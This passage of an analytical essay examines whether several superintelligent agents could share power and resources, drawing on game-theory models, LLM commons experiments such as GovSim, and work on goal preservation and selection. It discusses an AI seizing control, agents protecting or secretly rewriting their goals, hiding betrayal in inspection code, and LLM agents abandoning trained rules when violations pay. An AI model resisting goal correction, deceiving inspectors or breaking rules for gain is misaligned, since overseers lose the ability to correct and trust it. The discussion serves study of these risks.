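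The outcome seems to depend mostly on the early period, when leads are long compared with the time it takes to prepare a defence and all the agents can easily reach one another. A single winner looks likely if self-improvement is fast and the first agent is months ahead. In a close race with slower growth, several agents could complete their defences, and the coalition arguments would begin to apply. Stronger computer security would make this second outcome more likely whatever the agents' goals, because it would stop a hostile AI from seizing control and also stop a well-disposed one from disarming its hostile rivals.

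## Does scarcity of resources cause instability?

An agent can lose its place in a balance of power even if nobody attacks it, because its rivals may reach new resources first. Superintelligent agents would need energy, computing hardware, matter to build with and room to expand, but little farmland. The resources they need are plentiful. The Sun alone gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Whether there is enough for every agent depends on how many agents there are and how much each one wants.

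### Cheap copies

Robin Hanson, in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted on the economics website Econlib, recalls Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages fall to near subsistence when a population can grow faster than the economy's output. Malthus has been wrong about humans for two centuries because children take many years to raise and people in rich countries choose to have few of them.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered human minds that run on computers. A copy of a trained adult can start work at once, so the population can grow as fast as factories make hardware. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Suppose she earns 100 and thinks life is worth living on 20. She will agree to another copy whenever it can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan and keep more than 20. Each copy adds to the supply of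 lawyers, so the fee falls towards 20. A few willing minds are enough to bring down everyone's wages, even if most refuse to copy themselves.

Poverty of this kind doesn't have to lead to war. Total wealth rises as wages fall, and anyone who owns part of the new economy can get richer without working. Hanson points out that most societies contain groups that could seize power if they acted together, yet they rarely do, partly because members of a successful group would have to worry about who might be targeted next. He thinks violence is more likely between groups that live apart, so he recommends letting the copies trade and work with everyone else.

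The lawyer's copies compete because each has its own income to protect. A superintelligent agent whose copies all served one goal would not compete with itself, and would make copies much as a company buys machines. But it would still compete with other agents. If 19 agents never copied themselves and one doubled its numbers every year, its copies would make up about 98 percent of the population after ten years. That could change how power is divided, though it need not lead to conflict.

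### Exponential growth in a cubic space

Suppose an agent runs on a one-kilogram computer and the number of copies doubles every month. After 83 doublings, or just under seven years, the computers would weigh more than the Earth. After another 18 months, they would weigh more than the Sun. The agents would run out of energy or factories long before then.

Expanding into space only postpones the problem. Nothing travels faster than light, so agents that set out from one place can reach at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years within *t* years, and the sphere's volume grows with the cube of *t*. Between year 100 and year 200, that volume grows eightfold, while a population that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 10^30.

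Slower copying only delays scarcity. After *t* years, the volume is growing at a rate of 3/*t* per year, which is 3 percent after 100 years, 1 percent after 300 and 0.03 percent after 10,000. If matter is evenly spread, a population that keeps growing by 1 percent a year has less matter per head each year from year 300 onwards.

There is also a limit to how far anyone can reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts this limit at about 5 gigaparsecs, or 16 billion light years.

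Copying therefore has to slow eventually. The agents could agree on a limit, but each would gain by secretly exceeding it. Without a limit, they could end up like the ten agents in Hirshleifer's model, who could all survive until an eleventh arrived.

### How much is enough?

Whether agents can share scarce resources peacefully depends partly on whether limited resources can satisfy their goals. An agent that wants to preserve one library needs a building, some power and a few backups, and gains little from having more, but an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can use every atom it gets.

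Suppose two agents with the same kind of goal dispute 100 units of resources. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys a fifth of the resources, so the winner gets 80 and the loser gets nothing. The table shows the smallest share an agent would accept instead of fighting, for three ways its utility might depend on *x*, the number of units it has.

| Utility of *x* units | Least it accepts out of 100 | Least it accepts out of 10,000 |
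|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−*x*/10) | about 10 | about 10 |
| √*x* | 20 | 2,000 |
| *x* | 40 | 4,000 |

An agent with the goal in the top row achieves half of everything it could want with 10 units and 97 percent with 50, so almost any split of 10,000 units would satisfy two such agents. With the goal in the bottom row, every unit is worth as much as the last, and each agent insists on 40 percent of the total however much there is, so abundance doesn't make it easier for them to agree.

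Abundance could even make war more likely. If the war destroyed a fixed 20 units instead of a fifth of the total, two agents of the bottom kind fighting over 10,000 units would each demand at least 4,990. The range of acceptable deals would be only 0.2 percent of the total, so a slight disagreement about the odds of winning could leave no deal that both would accept.

The middle row shows that wanting more without limit is only part of the problem. An agent whose utility grows with the square root of its resources always wants more, but it will settle for half as much as the agent in the bottom row because it has more to lose by gambling. The most important factor is how quickly extra resources lose their value.

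Agents with satiable goals can still come into conflict if there aren't enough resources to satisfy them all. If two agents each need 60 units and have no use for fewer, they will have a serious dispute over 100 units but none over 120.

The easiest bargain might be between an agent that needs little and one that wants everything. Out of 10,000 units, the modest agent could keep 100 and let the other have the rest. But the other agent would then have 99 times as much, so the modest agent might want thousands of units for defence to protect the hundred it needs for its goal. Fear can make a satiable agent behave like an insatiable one, so a satiable agent is a good neighbour mainly where agents keep their promises or defence takes few resources. Hanson also expects evolution among copies to favour utility that is "linear up to near the point of total world wealth", which is the bottom row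 of the table.

### A shared lake

A resource that all the agents draw on raises a different problem from one they divide and keep. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, after they fish, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 become 100 again, and after a year each has caught 120 tons. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more.

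Agents that share a resource are tempted to take extra because each bears only part of the resulting loss. Suppose five agents fish the same lake, and taking one more ton now means two fewer tons next month. An agent that owned the whole lake would lose both tons. But if the five expect to share next month's fish equally, the one that takes the extra ton loses only 0.4 of a ton, so it comes out 0.6 ahead. With 50 agents, it would lose only 0.04. Copies that shared a single goal would count the full loss, however many there were.

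As in the arms game, the threat of future retaliation can stop agents from taking too much, but an agent has less reason to hold back if it expects the others to empty the lake this month anyway. The danger is greatest under open access, which *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) defines as a state in which nobody owns or regulates the resource. If the lake were divided into five ponds with one owner each, an owner that took too much would deplete only its own pond. Superintelligent agents could divide up solar collectors in the same way, but crowded orbits around the Sun would be harder to divide because one agent's debris can hit everyone's machines. Human communities have also preserved shared resources without dividing them, by watching one another and punishing overuse.

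### Language models at the lake

This lake comes from GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced to test whether language models could manage a common resource. Five copies of one model privately chose how much to catch, learned what the others had taken, and then talked. Other versions replaced the lake with a pasture or a polluted river. The resource collapsed if it fell below 5 units.

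Most of the 15 models did badly, and the smaller ones typically ruined the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full 12 months in 53 percent of its runs. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from talking, overuse rose by about 22 percent. Agents survived four months longer on average when reminded what would happen if everyone took too much. Adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33 percent, although in some runs the other agents persuaded it to fish less.

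Those models are now very old, and poor arithmetic caused part of their trouble. But better arithmetic doesn't fully solve the problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models on a similar task and found that some, including o4-mini, reasoned almost perfectly about several parts of it and still depleted the pool early.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) varied scarcity directly in groups of five agents, using eight newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 tons a month to survive, so a group needed 35. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under those that passed. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

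| Sustainable catch by the end | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
| 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the top row could be luck, since it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The effect of scarcity is much clearer. In the hardest setting, the lake could eventually feed only four agents, and the groups rarely decided who should leave. Agents often proposed laws to expel members, but only 3.4 percent of these passed under majority voting in that setting. Most of the proposals that named whom to expel would have removed at least two agents at once, often including the agent who proposed it.

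In a separate test, Rehm gave voters different versions of the same law. When the preview named the agent that the law would remove, 8 percent voted for it. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview named nobody, 55 percent voted for it. Most voters in that version mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so they understood what the law could do. This suggests a society should settle how to share a shortage before anyone knows who will bear it.

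A shared reserve made it less necessary to remove an agent. When the agents started with 100 tons in a common treasury, the survival rate in the hardest setting rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. Letting the agents reason longer raised the survival rate by the same amount, but in every one of those successful runs an agent was removed.

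### When everyone wants in at once

Some scarce resources are never used up but can serve only a limited number of users at a time, such as charging stations and radio channels. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If there was room for everyone who tried, each of them gained 1 point and each agent that held back lost 1. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and the scores were reversed.

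The agents ran on small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted how many would try next. A program that knew the capacity turned this prediction into a probability that there would be room. The agents knew neither the capacity nor how many rivals they had. Each agent had a disposition to act on the prediction or against it. Given a 30 percent chance of room, a pure follower tried 30 percent of the time and a pure anti-follower 70 percent.

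Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | How the agents decided |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin-flips, with a chance of trying equal to capacity divided by population |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapted to results |
| 3 | Different models, with no adaptation |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapted |
| 5 | As in level 4, but agents also sensed one another's dispositions and formed groups |

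Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically and ran each of the others 20 times at every capacity, for 500 rounds per run. At low capacity, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least and level 2 overloaded it most. At high capacity, levels 4 and 5 hardly ever overloaded it. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the population, and there was a crossover at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

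At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. This limited the damage when resources were scarce, because demand swings most when all the agents move together. A group's contribution to the variance of demand can grow with the square of its size, which gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 for this split, compared with 49 for a single group of seven. When resources were plentiful, the split made overload slightly worse.

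At a capacity of one, the followers at level 5 won 84.2 percent of their rounds, the highest rate in the experiment, while the resource overloaded 91.5 percent of the time. Johnson concludes that forming tribes benefits individuals most when the group does worst. But followers could win by using the resource only in the 8.5 percent of rounds without an overload, so at least about nine tenths of their wins must have come from holding back when it was overloaded. Despite their high win rate, they got little use out of the resource.

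The comparison with coin-flippers also needs care, because how often they try is set using the ratio of capacity to population, which the other agents didn't know. I calculate from the binomial formula that they overload the resource 26 percent of the time at a capacity of one and 34 percent at a capacity of six, because they try more often when there is more room. The level 5 agents avoided overload at high capacities partly by leaving room unused, with only three or four trying on average even when the resource could serve six.

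*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested a similar game on larger models, with three or four agents who knew the capacity and the size of the group. With four agents and room for two, a group including GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8 percent, and agents deciding by coin flip would do so in 31.25 percent. The gap between large and small models is weak evidence that capability makes overloading worse, because other things also changed between runs, including the personalities assigned to the agents, which had a large effect. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overloaded the resource 25 percent of the time and optimists 89 percent.

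The better-supported explanation is that similar agents make similar choices. Suppose 100 agents each try to get a scarce resource half the time. If they choose independently, the number who try typically differs from 50 by about 5. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents, it typically differs by about 16. Superintelligent agents descended from one design could be much more strongly correlated.

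Current models still have this problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents correct evidence that a failed server was working again. It could handle six jobs, and a second server could handle two. All nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the recovered server, so three jobs failed while the other server stood idle. This wasn't an equilibrium, because any one of them could have raised its chance of success from two thirds to certainty by switching. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, spread the jobs out and got more of them done.

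### What changes when agents can talk

If giving each agent a different number helps that much, agents that could bargain should find crowding easy to solve. If a resource had room for only one of seven agents, they could take turns, and it would never be overloaded or idle. They could also auction places, or let those with urgent jobs go first and compensate the others later.

Johnson's scoring would not reward agents for taking turns. When the resource has room for one agent, perfect turn-taking gives the group a total of −5 per round, because the six who wait each lose a point. If two agents try to use it at once, the total is +3. Agents that bargained to raise their joint score would therefore agree to overload the resource. Exceeding capacity by one agent also gives a better total when the capacity is two, but a worse one when it is four or more, so the incentive reverses near the point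 where Johnson's curves cross. The experiment is useful evidence about simple devices that can't communicate, but it provides very little evidence about whether superintelligent agents would share a scarce resource peacefully.

GovSim is a better guide, because its agents can talk and, in Rehm's version, make laws. In its hardest setting, there is not enough for everyone, and talking can't change that. Even there, superintelligent agents would have options that the fishing agents lacked. An agent could run more slowly or, if it trusted the others to wake it, store a copy of itself and wait until resources were more plentiful.

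### The race for the stars

Distance could prevent agents from talking before they act. Two colonies ten light years apart need 20 years to exchange a question and an answer, so each may have to decide where to send its next ships before it hears what the other has done.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star by launching "seeds". Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so whoever lands first keeps it. If the colonists vary enough and the process lasts long enough, those at the frontier will be the ones that travel as fast as they can without dying out. At that speed, an average of only one seed per colony survives to found another. If two survived, the colonists could launch earlier or fly faster, accept fewer surviving seeds, and overtake the rest. The race therefore uses up resources that the colonists could have used for whatever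 they value, and a colony that stops to use them that way falls behind.

Sandberg considers much longer jumps, straight to other galaxies, which leave fewer generations for competition to shape the travellers. But if two groups start together and each can see the other's plans, the richer group can send the same probes to the same places at a higher speed and take everything. If the poorer group concentrated on a few targets, the richer one could concentrate on them too. Only secrecy, luck or a practical limit on speed would give the poorer group much of a chance.

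A group that launches later can still arrive first if it travels faster. Over a billion light years, a gain in speed of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. The richer group could therefore wait for better technology, while the poorer group would have a reason to launch early and in secret.

Sandberg assumes that nobody will try to take a system that someone else has settled, because the owners could destroy its resources before the invader got any use from them. If so, the race would be peaceful. The dangerous time would be just before it, when a poorer agent that expects to lose nearly everything can still attack the launch sites. This is the problem of the declining power again, and the stakes are very high because seven eighths of the volume within reach lies in the outer half of the distance.

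An agent with a satiable goal might be content with a few nearby stars. Agents that always want more would need a treaty, perhaps one that gave each a different region of the sky. They would probably have to build the treaty into their probes before launch, because a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would be very hard to inspect or stop. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. For agents that start from one solar system, that era would probably be the years before the first launch, while they can still inspect one another's probes.

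## Would the agents' goals stay the same?

A treaty built into a space probe before launch works only if the probe still has the goal of obeying it on arrival. Most of the bargains in the earlier sections also assume that agents keep the goals they had when they made the deal. There is a good argument that a superintelligent agent would try to keep its goals, but it might fail, or have reasons to change them deliberately. The mix of goals in a population can also shift even if no member's goals change.

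### Why an agent would protect its goals

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips considers becoming an agent that wants staples. It has to judge the change by its current goals, and a future self that wanted staples would make few paperclips, so it refuses. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) described such tendencies as "drives" that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless something counteracted them.

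Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls an agent's reason to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips would still abandon one steel mill for a better one. Bostrom thinks keeping its final goals may matter more to a software agent than survival, because it can lose any particular copy of itself as long as something with the same goals carries on. If such agents also swapped memories and skills, it might make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies or personalities.

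The argument assumes that the agent has definite goals to protect. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the 2008 paper, Omohundro gives a reason to expect this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and other agents can profit from this. A self-improving agent would look for such weaknesses before anyone exploited them and end up with consistent preferences that it could write down as a utility function.

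Bostrom replies that an agent has little reason to remove all its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. This is a fair point about a lone superintelligent agent, but it is weaker for a society of them.

An agent with vaguer goals may not resist change. Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. People also change their values knowingly, as when someone who doesn't yet care much about children decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake.

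### Upgrades that might go wrong

An agent that wants to keep its goals may not be able to. Omohundro expects agents to think very carefully before modifying themselves, because a subtle mistake in their goals could spoil everything they do afterwards. But an upgrade can be useful enough to justify some risk of such a mistake.

Suppose each upgrade doubles the number of paperclips an agent can make, but has a 1 percent chance of corrupting its goals so that it never makes another. Upgrading multiplies the expected number of paperclips by 1.98, so an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will accept, and will accept each later upgrade for the same reason. After 100 upgrades, there is only about a 37 percent chance that it still wants paperclips, even though each upgrade it chose raised the expected number. It would refuse an upgrade only if the risk of corruption were above 50 percent.

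An agent whose goals had diminishing returns would be more cautious. But caution puts an agent at a disadvantage if its rivals are upgrading quickly, so competition could make agents accept risks to their goals that they would avoid if they were alone.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests that an agent could protect its goals during an upgrade by first copying itself and giving the copy the power to reverse the upgrade within a set period. The copy would still have the old goals, so it would object if the new version had lost them. But the new version would also be more capable, and might be able to hide this loss from the copy.

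### Changing goals on purpose

Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with identifying an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even if taking revenge would set back its other goals, and then show the new function to its rivals. If they believe it, they will be less likely to attack. The agent may therefore achieve more of its original goals than if it had left its utility function unchanged.

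Agents can use the same method to make their promises credible. In the arms game, a contract that took 3 points from anyone who armed kept both agents from arming. Without a contract, each agent could give itself a dislike of arming that subtracts 3 points, but only when the other agent has the same dislike. Arming against a peaceful partner would then be worth 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for holding back. By their old goals, each agent would get 3 rather than the 1 it would get if both armed.

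*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this idea. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) It gives three conditions that would usually have to hold before an agent changed its goals: the agent expects the change to help achieve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An agent that quickly became the most powerful in the world would care little about how others treated it, so it would probably leave its goals alone. The argument for stable goals is therefore weaker in a world where several agents hold power.

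Some of these changes would make an agent harder to threaten. It could come to hate giving in to blackmail so much that nobody would bother to blackmail it. A paperclip maker that expected to meet enemies could visibly develop a horror of green paperclips. The enemies might then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of making paperclips.

Other changes to the agents' goals could cause conflict. An agent that came to prefer nothing to less than 80 percent of a disputed sum would often get 80 percent, but two such agents bargaining with each other would get nothing. This is a commitment race in which the agents bind themselves by changing what they want.

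### How much of itself would an agent give up?

In Miller and colleagues' central example, each agent plays a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma with a random partner every day. The partners can cooperate reliably only by showing that their goals favour cooperation. An agent gives a fraction *p* of the weight in its utility function to influencing other agents in this way, and the remaining 1 − *p* to everything else it wants. The more weight it gives to influence, the more resources it earns.

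Suppose an agent earns 60 + 40*p* units a day. If survival costs 60 units a day, it can set *p* to zero and care only about paperclips. But agents that earn more can pay more for energy, and they drive up its price. When survival costs 80 units, every survivor has a *p* of at least 0.5. When it costs 98, every survivor has a *p* of at least 0.95, so at most a twentieth of its original concerns remain. At each step the agent prefers the change to dying, because it could make no paperclips if it died.

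Miller and colleagues conclude that agents in an extremely competitive world would give up nearly all their original goals, and might all end up with almost the same utility function. In such a world, as they define it, many agents compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, all the agents have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition.

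Much of the argument depends on the last condition. The agents could agree to keep *p* below, say, 0.5, and all would be better off as judged by their original goals. But each would then be tempted to cheat. A paperclip maker that had promised to keep at least half its weight on paperclips might secretly go lower and reveal this only to a neighbour whose help it wanted. Miller and colleagues are unsure whether the agents could escape this dilemma. Cheating would at least be harder than it is in many other agreements, because changing its goals helps an agent only if another agent can see the change.

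The model also treats a goal's weight as if it were the share of effort the agent devotes to it. As the example of merging showed, an agent that gives one goal slightly more weight than another may devote all its effort to the first. An agent with a *p* of 0.95 might therefore make no paperclips. But if influence stopped being useful after a certain point, the agent might make a great many.

An agent can also make a series of reasonable changes to its goals and end up with a very bad result by the goals it started with. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker secure an alliance by both adopting goals that give equal weight to the two products. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. War would leave them able to make 20 units of each product, while surrender would mean 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips.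 By their shared goals, surrender is worth 50 and war 20, so they surrender. The former paperclip maker now hates paperclips, although it agreed to both changes.

The agent could have protected itself by adding a rule that any later change must also look good by the standard of its first goal. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it. Allies would also worry about a hidden program that restored the old goals later. The agent would want to find and remove such a program too, because by then it would have the new goals and want to keep them.

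### How a population changes when no agent does

Suppose 99 percent of agents want one thing and 1 percent want another. Every copy keeps its original's goals exactly, but the rare type multiplies 1 percent faster than the common type. The ratio of rare to common agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each period. The two types are equally common once the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01, or about 462 periods.

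| Periods | Share of the faster-growing type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 231 | 9% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 693 | 91% |
| 924 | 99% |

The faster type takes centuries to reach a majority if a period is a year, but less than three weeks if a period is an hour. Even a type that began as one agent in a million would need only three times as long, about 1,390 periods, to reach half the population.

The common type can lose share even while it grows. If it grows by 2 percent per period, it will be about 9,400 times as numerous after 462 periods but make up only half the population. Bostrom distinguishes losing share from dying out, but considers both disastrous if the losing type is the one worth having. Even if the winners never took resources that others owned, they would claim most of the unowned ones.

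Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully the variants spread. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that selection will favour AIs because they will outperform humans and can improve much faster than humans evolve. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, adds that selection often favours selfish traits, meaning traits that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. An AI can have such traits without intending harm, for example if it reduces human control by helping people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand.

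This argument is mainly about AIs and humans, and it doesn't show which goals would spread among superintelligent agents. Where agents can inspect one another, selection might favour those that keep promises, as in the model of Miller and colleagues, but in small groups ranked by relative success, it might favour spite. In general, we can predict only that goals which help an agent spread will become more common, whether or not anyone likes them.

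### Futures that nobody chose

Bostrom describes two ways selection could go wrong among human minds running on computers. In the first, minds save money by buying standard modules for arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those that prefer to do their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the minds remain conscious, but endless dull work is the best way to multiply, so play, friendship and art disappear.

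Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can support one, but advanced minds could hire an auditor to confirm their abilities using far fewer resources. He does not predict either future, and argues only that we have no good reason to trust evolution to avoid them.

Reliable copying can prevent random errors, but agents also change as they learn, combine modules and add new abilities. To prevent every unexpected change, a society might have to ban individual experiments and social change. Even then, the population's goals could still shift, because some of its original members might already have the goals that selection favours.

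Bostrom's preferred solution is to change which ways of life succeed, for example by subsidising valuable ones and taxing practices that threaten them. A power with competitors would struggle to do this. Suppose two equal powers could each grow by 10 percent a year, but one spends part of its income on art and grows by 9 percent. After 100 years it has about 29 percent of their combined wealth, and after 500 years about 1 percent. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

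Bostrom also considers how agents that care about more than growth might survive without a singleton. In a war over resources, they could ally with more efficient agents. If the allies could make permanently binding guarantees to each other, those on the winning side would be safe afterwards. But a victorious alliance that enforced such guarantees would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a more dangerous route.

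In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a world an "evolutionary future" if competition takes it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

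Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- a world government that can ban practices which are advantageous but unwanted;
- strong coordination among many independent powers, which agree to restrain themselves;
- a defensive advantage so strong that a group can ignore its competitors and still survive.

None of these conditions guarantees a chosen future, but it is hard to see how such a future could come about without at least one of them. Someone who gives each condition a 60 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail should put the chance that none holds at 6.4 percent. To get that below 1 percent, they would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80 percent. Assadi uses the calculation to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger, and doesn't defend any particular numbers.

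Many countries keep practices that look like competitive disadvantages, which may seem to contradict this argument. Assadi gives the example of regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels. One explanation is that technology changes too quickly for selection to have much effect. In the example above, the faster type's share would have risen only from 1 percent to 1.6 percent if a new technology removed its advantage after 50 periods. Rapid change might also protect superintelligent agents from selection while they were still making discoveries, but not once they had discovered nearly everything useful.

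### Could the agents see it coming?

Unlike bacteria, superintelligent agents could discuss how natural selection affects them. If 20 agents saw that unlimited copying would leave none of them with what they wanted, they could agree to limit copying, and they might have much better ways to enforce the agreement than human governments do.

Assadi accepts that someone who expects near-perfect coordination among advanced AIs could reasonably consider an evolutionary future very unlikely, but isn't convinced they would coordinate that well. One reason is that jointly written software can hide a betrayal. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection code that secretly cheated but looked harmless to expert readers. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead. Superintelligent inspectors would catch that trick,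 but superintelligent cheats might write code that is harder to detect.

Another reply is that agents don't have to change their goals to compete. An agent that wants to fill a galaxy with music can spend the next million years expanding as fast as its rivals, and start on the music once it is safe. Bostrom similarly points out that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe to build defences and computers to plan with. If agents with many different goals all expand in the same way, selection has no differences in behaviour to act on, and the original mixture of goals survives.

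This is a strong reply if the competition eventually ends. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years, after which their owners could stop worrying about rivals elsewhere. The reply is weaker if the competition never ends, because the agent can then never safely start making music. It also works only for patient agents, since those that want music now will spend resources on it and fall behind. Selection will therefore still favour goals that can be postponed.

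Foresight can even speed the process up. Bostrom points out that a power that expects its way of life to become uncompetitive may abandon it before a rival forces it to. Foresight therefore helps most when agents can coordinate, or when defence is strong enough that they don't need to.

### Evidence from current AI agents

Experiments with current AI agents can test whether values last through repeated conversation, but not whether a superintelligent agent would protect its own. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,238 agents the backgrounds and values of real people who had answered the World Values Survey. The values lay on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. The agents held 3,895 conversations, about six per agent on average, on subjects such as retirement ages and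 water limits for farmers. After each conversation, an agent stored a summary and noted whether it meant to revise its values.

Another language model then judged which values each agent had expressed. The table uses the stricter of the study's two standards.

| Model | Expressed its assigned values in the first two conversations | Changed over its whole history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
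| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Most agents never clearly expressed the values they were supposed to have, but few changed afterwards. Agents instructed to be persuasive were especially likely to get their values wrong. In a smaller test of 82 agents, removing the personal details and leaving only the values raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44.2 to 71 percent.

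The population as a whole differed greatly from the one Atif and colleagues had designed. They assigned traditional, survival-oriented values to 10.3 percent of agents, but by the end the judge found them in 18.4 percent with GPT-4o and 39.2 percent with Gemma. Since so few agents changed later, most of this difference must have been present from the start. It is stronger evidence that giving an agent particular values is difficult than that those values drift.

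Low drift over six conversations is also weak evidence of long-term stability. If 2 percent of agents changed every six conversations and none changed back, half would have changed after about 210 conversations. Superintelligent agents might have that many in a second. But the rate might fall as agents became more settled, and these agents were playing characters, so their own goals were not at stake.

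*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studies how a group settles on a shared convention when no option is better than another. Agents repeatedly named the same object. In each step, one agent chose a name, and another added it to its memory and became more likely to use it. One agent's arbitrary choice thus became evidence for the next, and could grow into a consensus. Tanaka calls this "memetic drift", by analogy with the random changes that spread through small biological populations.

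In groups of eight GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run. In groups of 800, "Cat" won consistently, because the model had a slight bias towards it. In Tanaka's mathematical model, the favoured name wins with a probability of about

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*mNh*/*α*))

where *N* is the number of agents, *h* is the strength of the bias, *m* is the number of samples in each message and *α* is how far a listener moves towards what it hears. Suppose the bias is 0.01, each message contains one sample and listeners move halfway. The favoured name wins 54 percent of the time with eight agents, and almost always with 800. With ten samples in each message, it wins 83 percent of the time even in the group of eight.

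Further tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the model's predictions about how group size affects the speed of agreement. But the agents were only agreeing on names, and an agent that loses nothing by saying "Cat" has no reason to resist. If the result carries over to superintelligent agents, it would probably apply only to matters they were nearly indifferent about. On those matters, a small group might settle on a convention by chance, while a very large population that shared a design would amplify any slight bias in that design.

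Agents that learn from results may be less stable. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), Han and colleagues let language-model agents revise their strategies through experience. Agents that began by following the rules from their training quickly moved away from them when breaking them brought better results, and in groups, successful violations spread by imitation. The agents seem to have followed the rules only while doing so was useful. Under Omohundro's argument, an agent has no reason to protect such rules, so the result is a warning about how developers instil goals rather than evidence against the argument.

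### Agreements made under old goals

In the earlier dispute over 100 units of resources, agent A has a satiable goal and would accept about 10 units rather than fight, while agent B values every unit equally and insists on at least 40. They sign a treaty that gives A 15 units and B 85.

A's goals then drift until it values every unit as much as B does. It now prefers war to any share below 40, so the treaty no longer gives it a reason to keep the peace. A new division that gave each side between 40 and 60 units would be better for both than war, but B would accept it only if it believed that A had really changed. An agent with modest goals could gain 25 units or more by pretending its goals had grown. If A's goals really have changed but B thinks A is bluffing and refuses to give in, the two go to war.

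If agents could inspect each other's goals, B would know that A's goals had really changed, but A might then rewrite its goals deliberately to force a better deal. A treaty could ban such rewrites, but it would have to allow changes that make agents more trustworthy. The agents could also bind themselves with programs that enforce the original division whatever they later want, or hand the disputed resources to a joint successor. A would then keep to a treaty it no longer wanted, and would have a strong incentive to look for a loophole.

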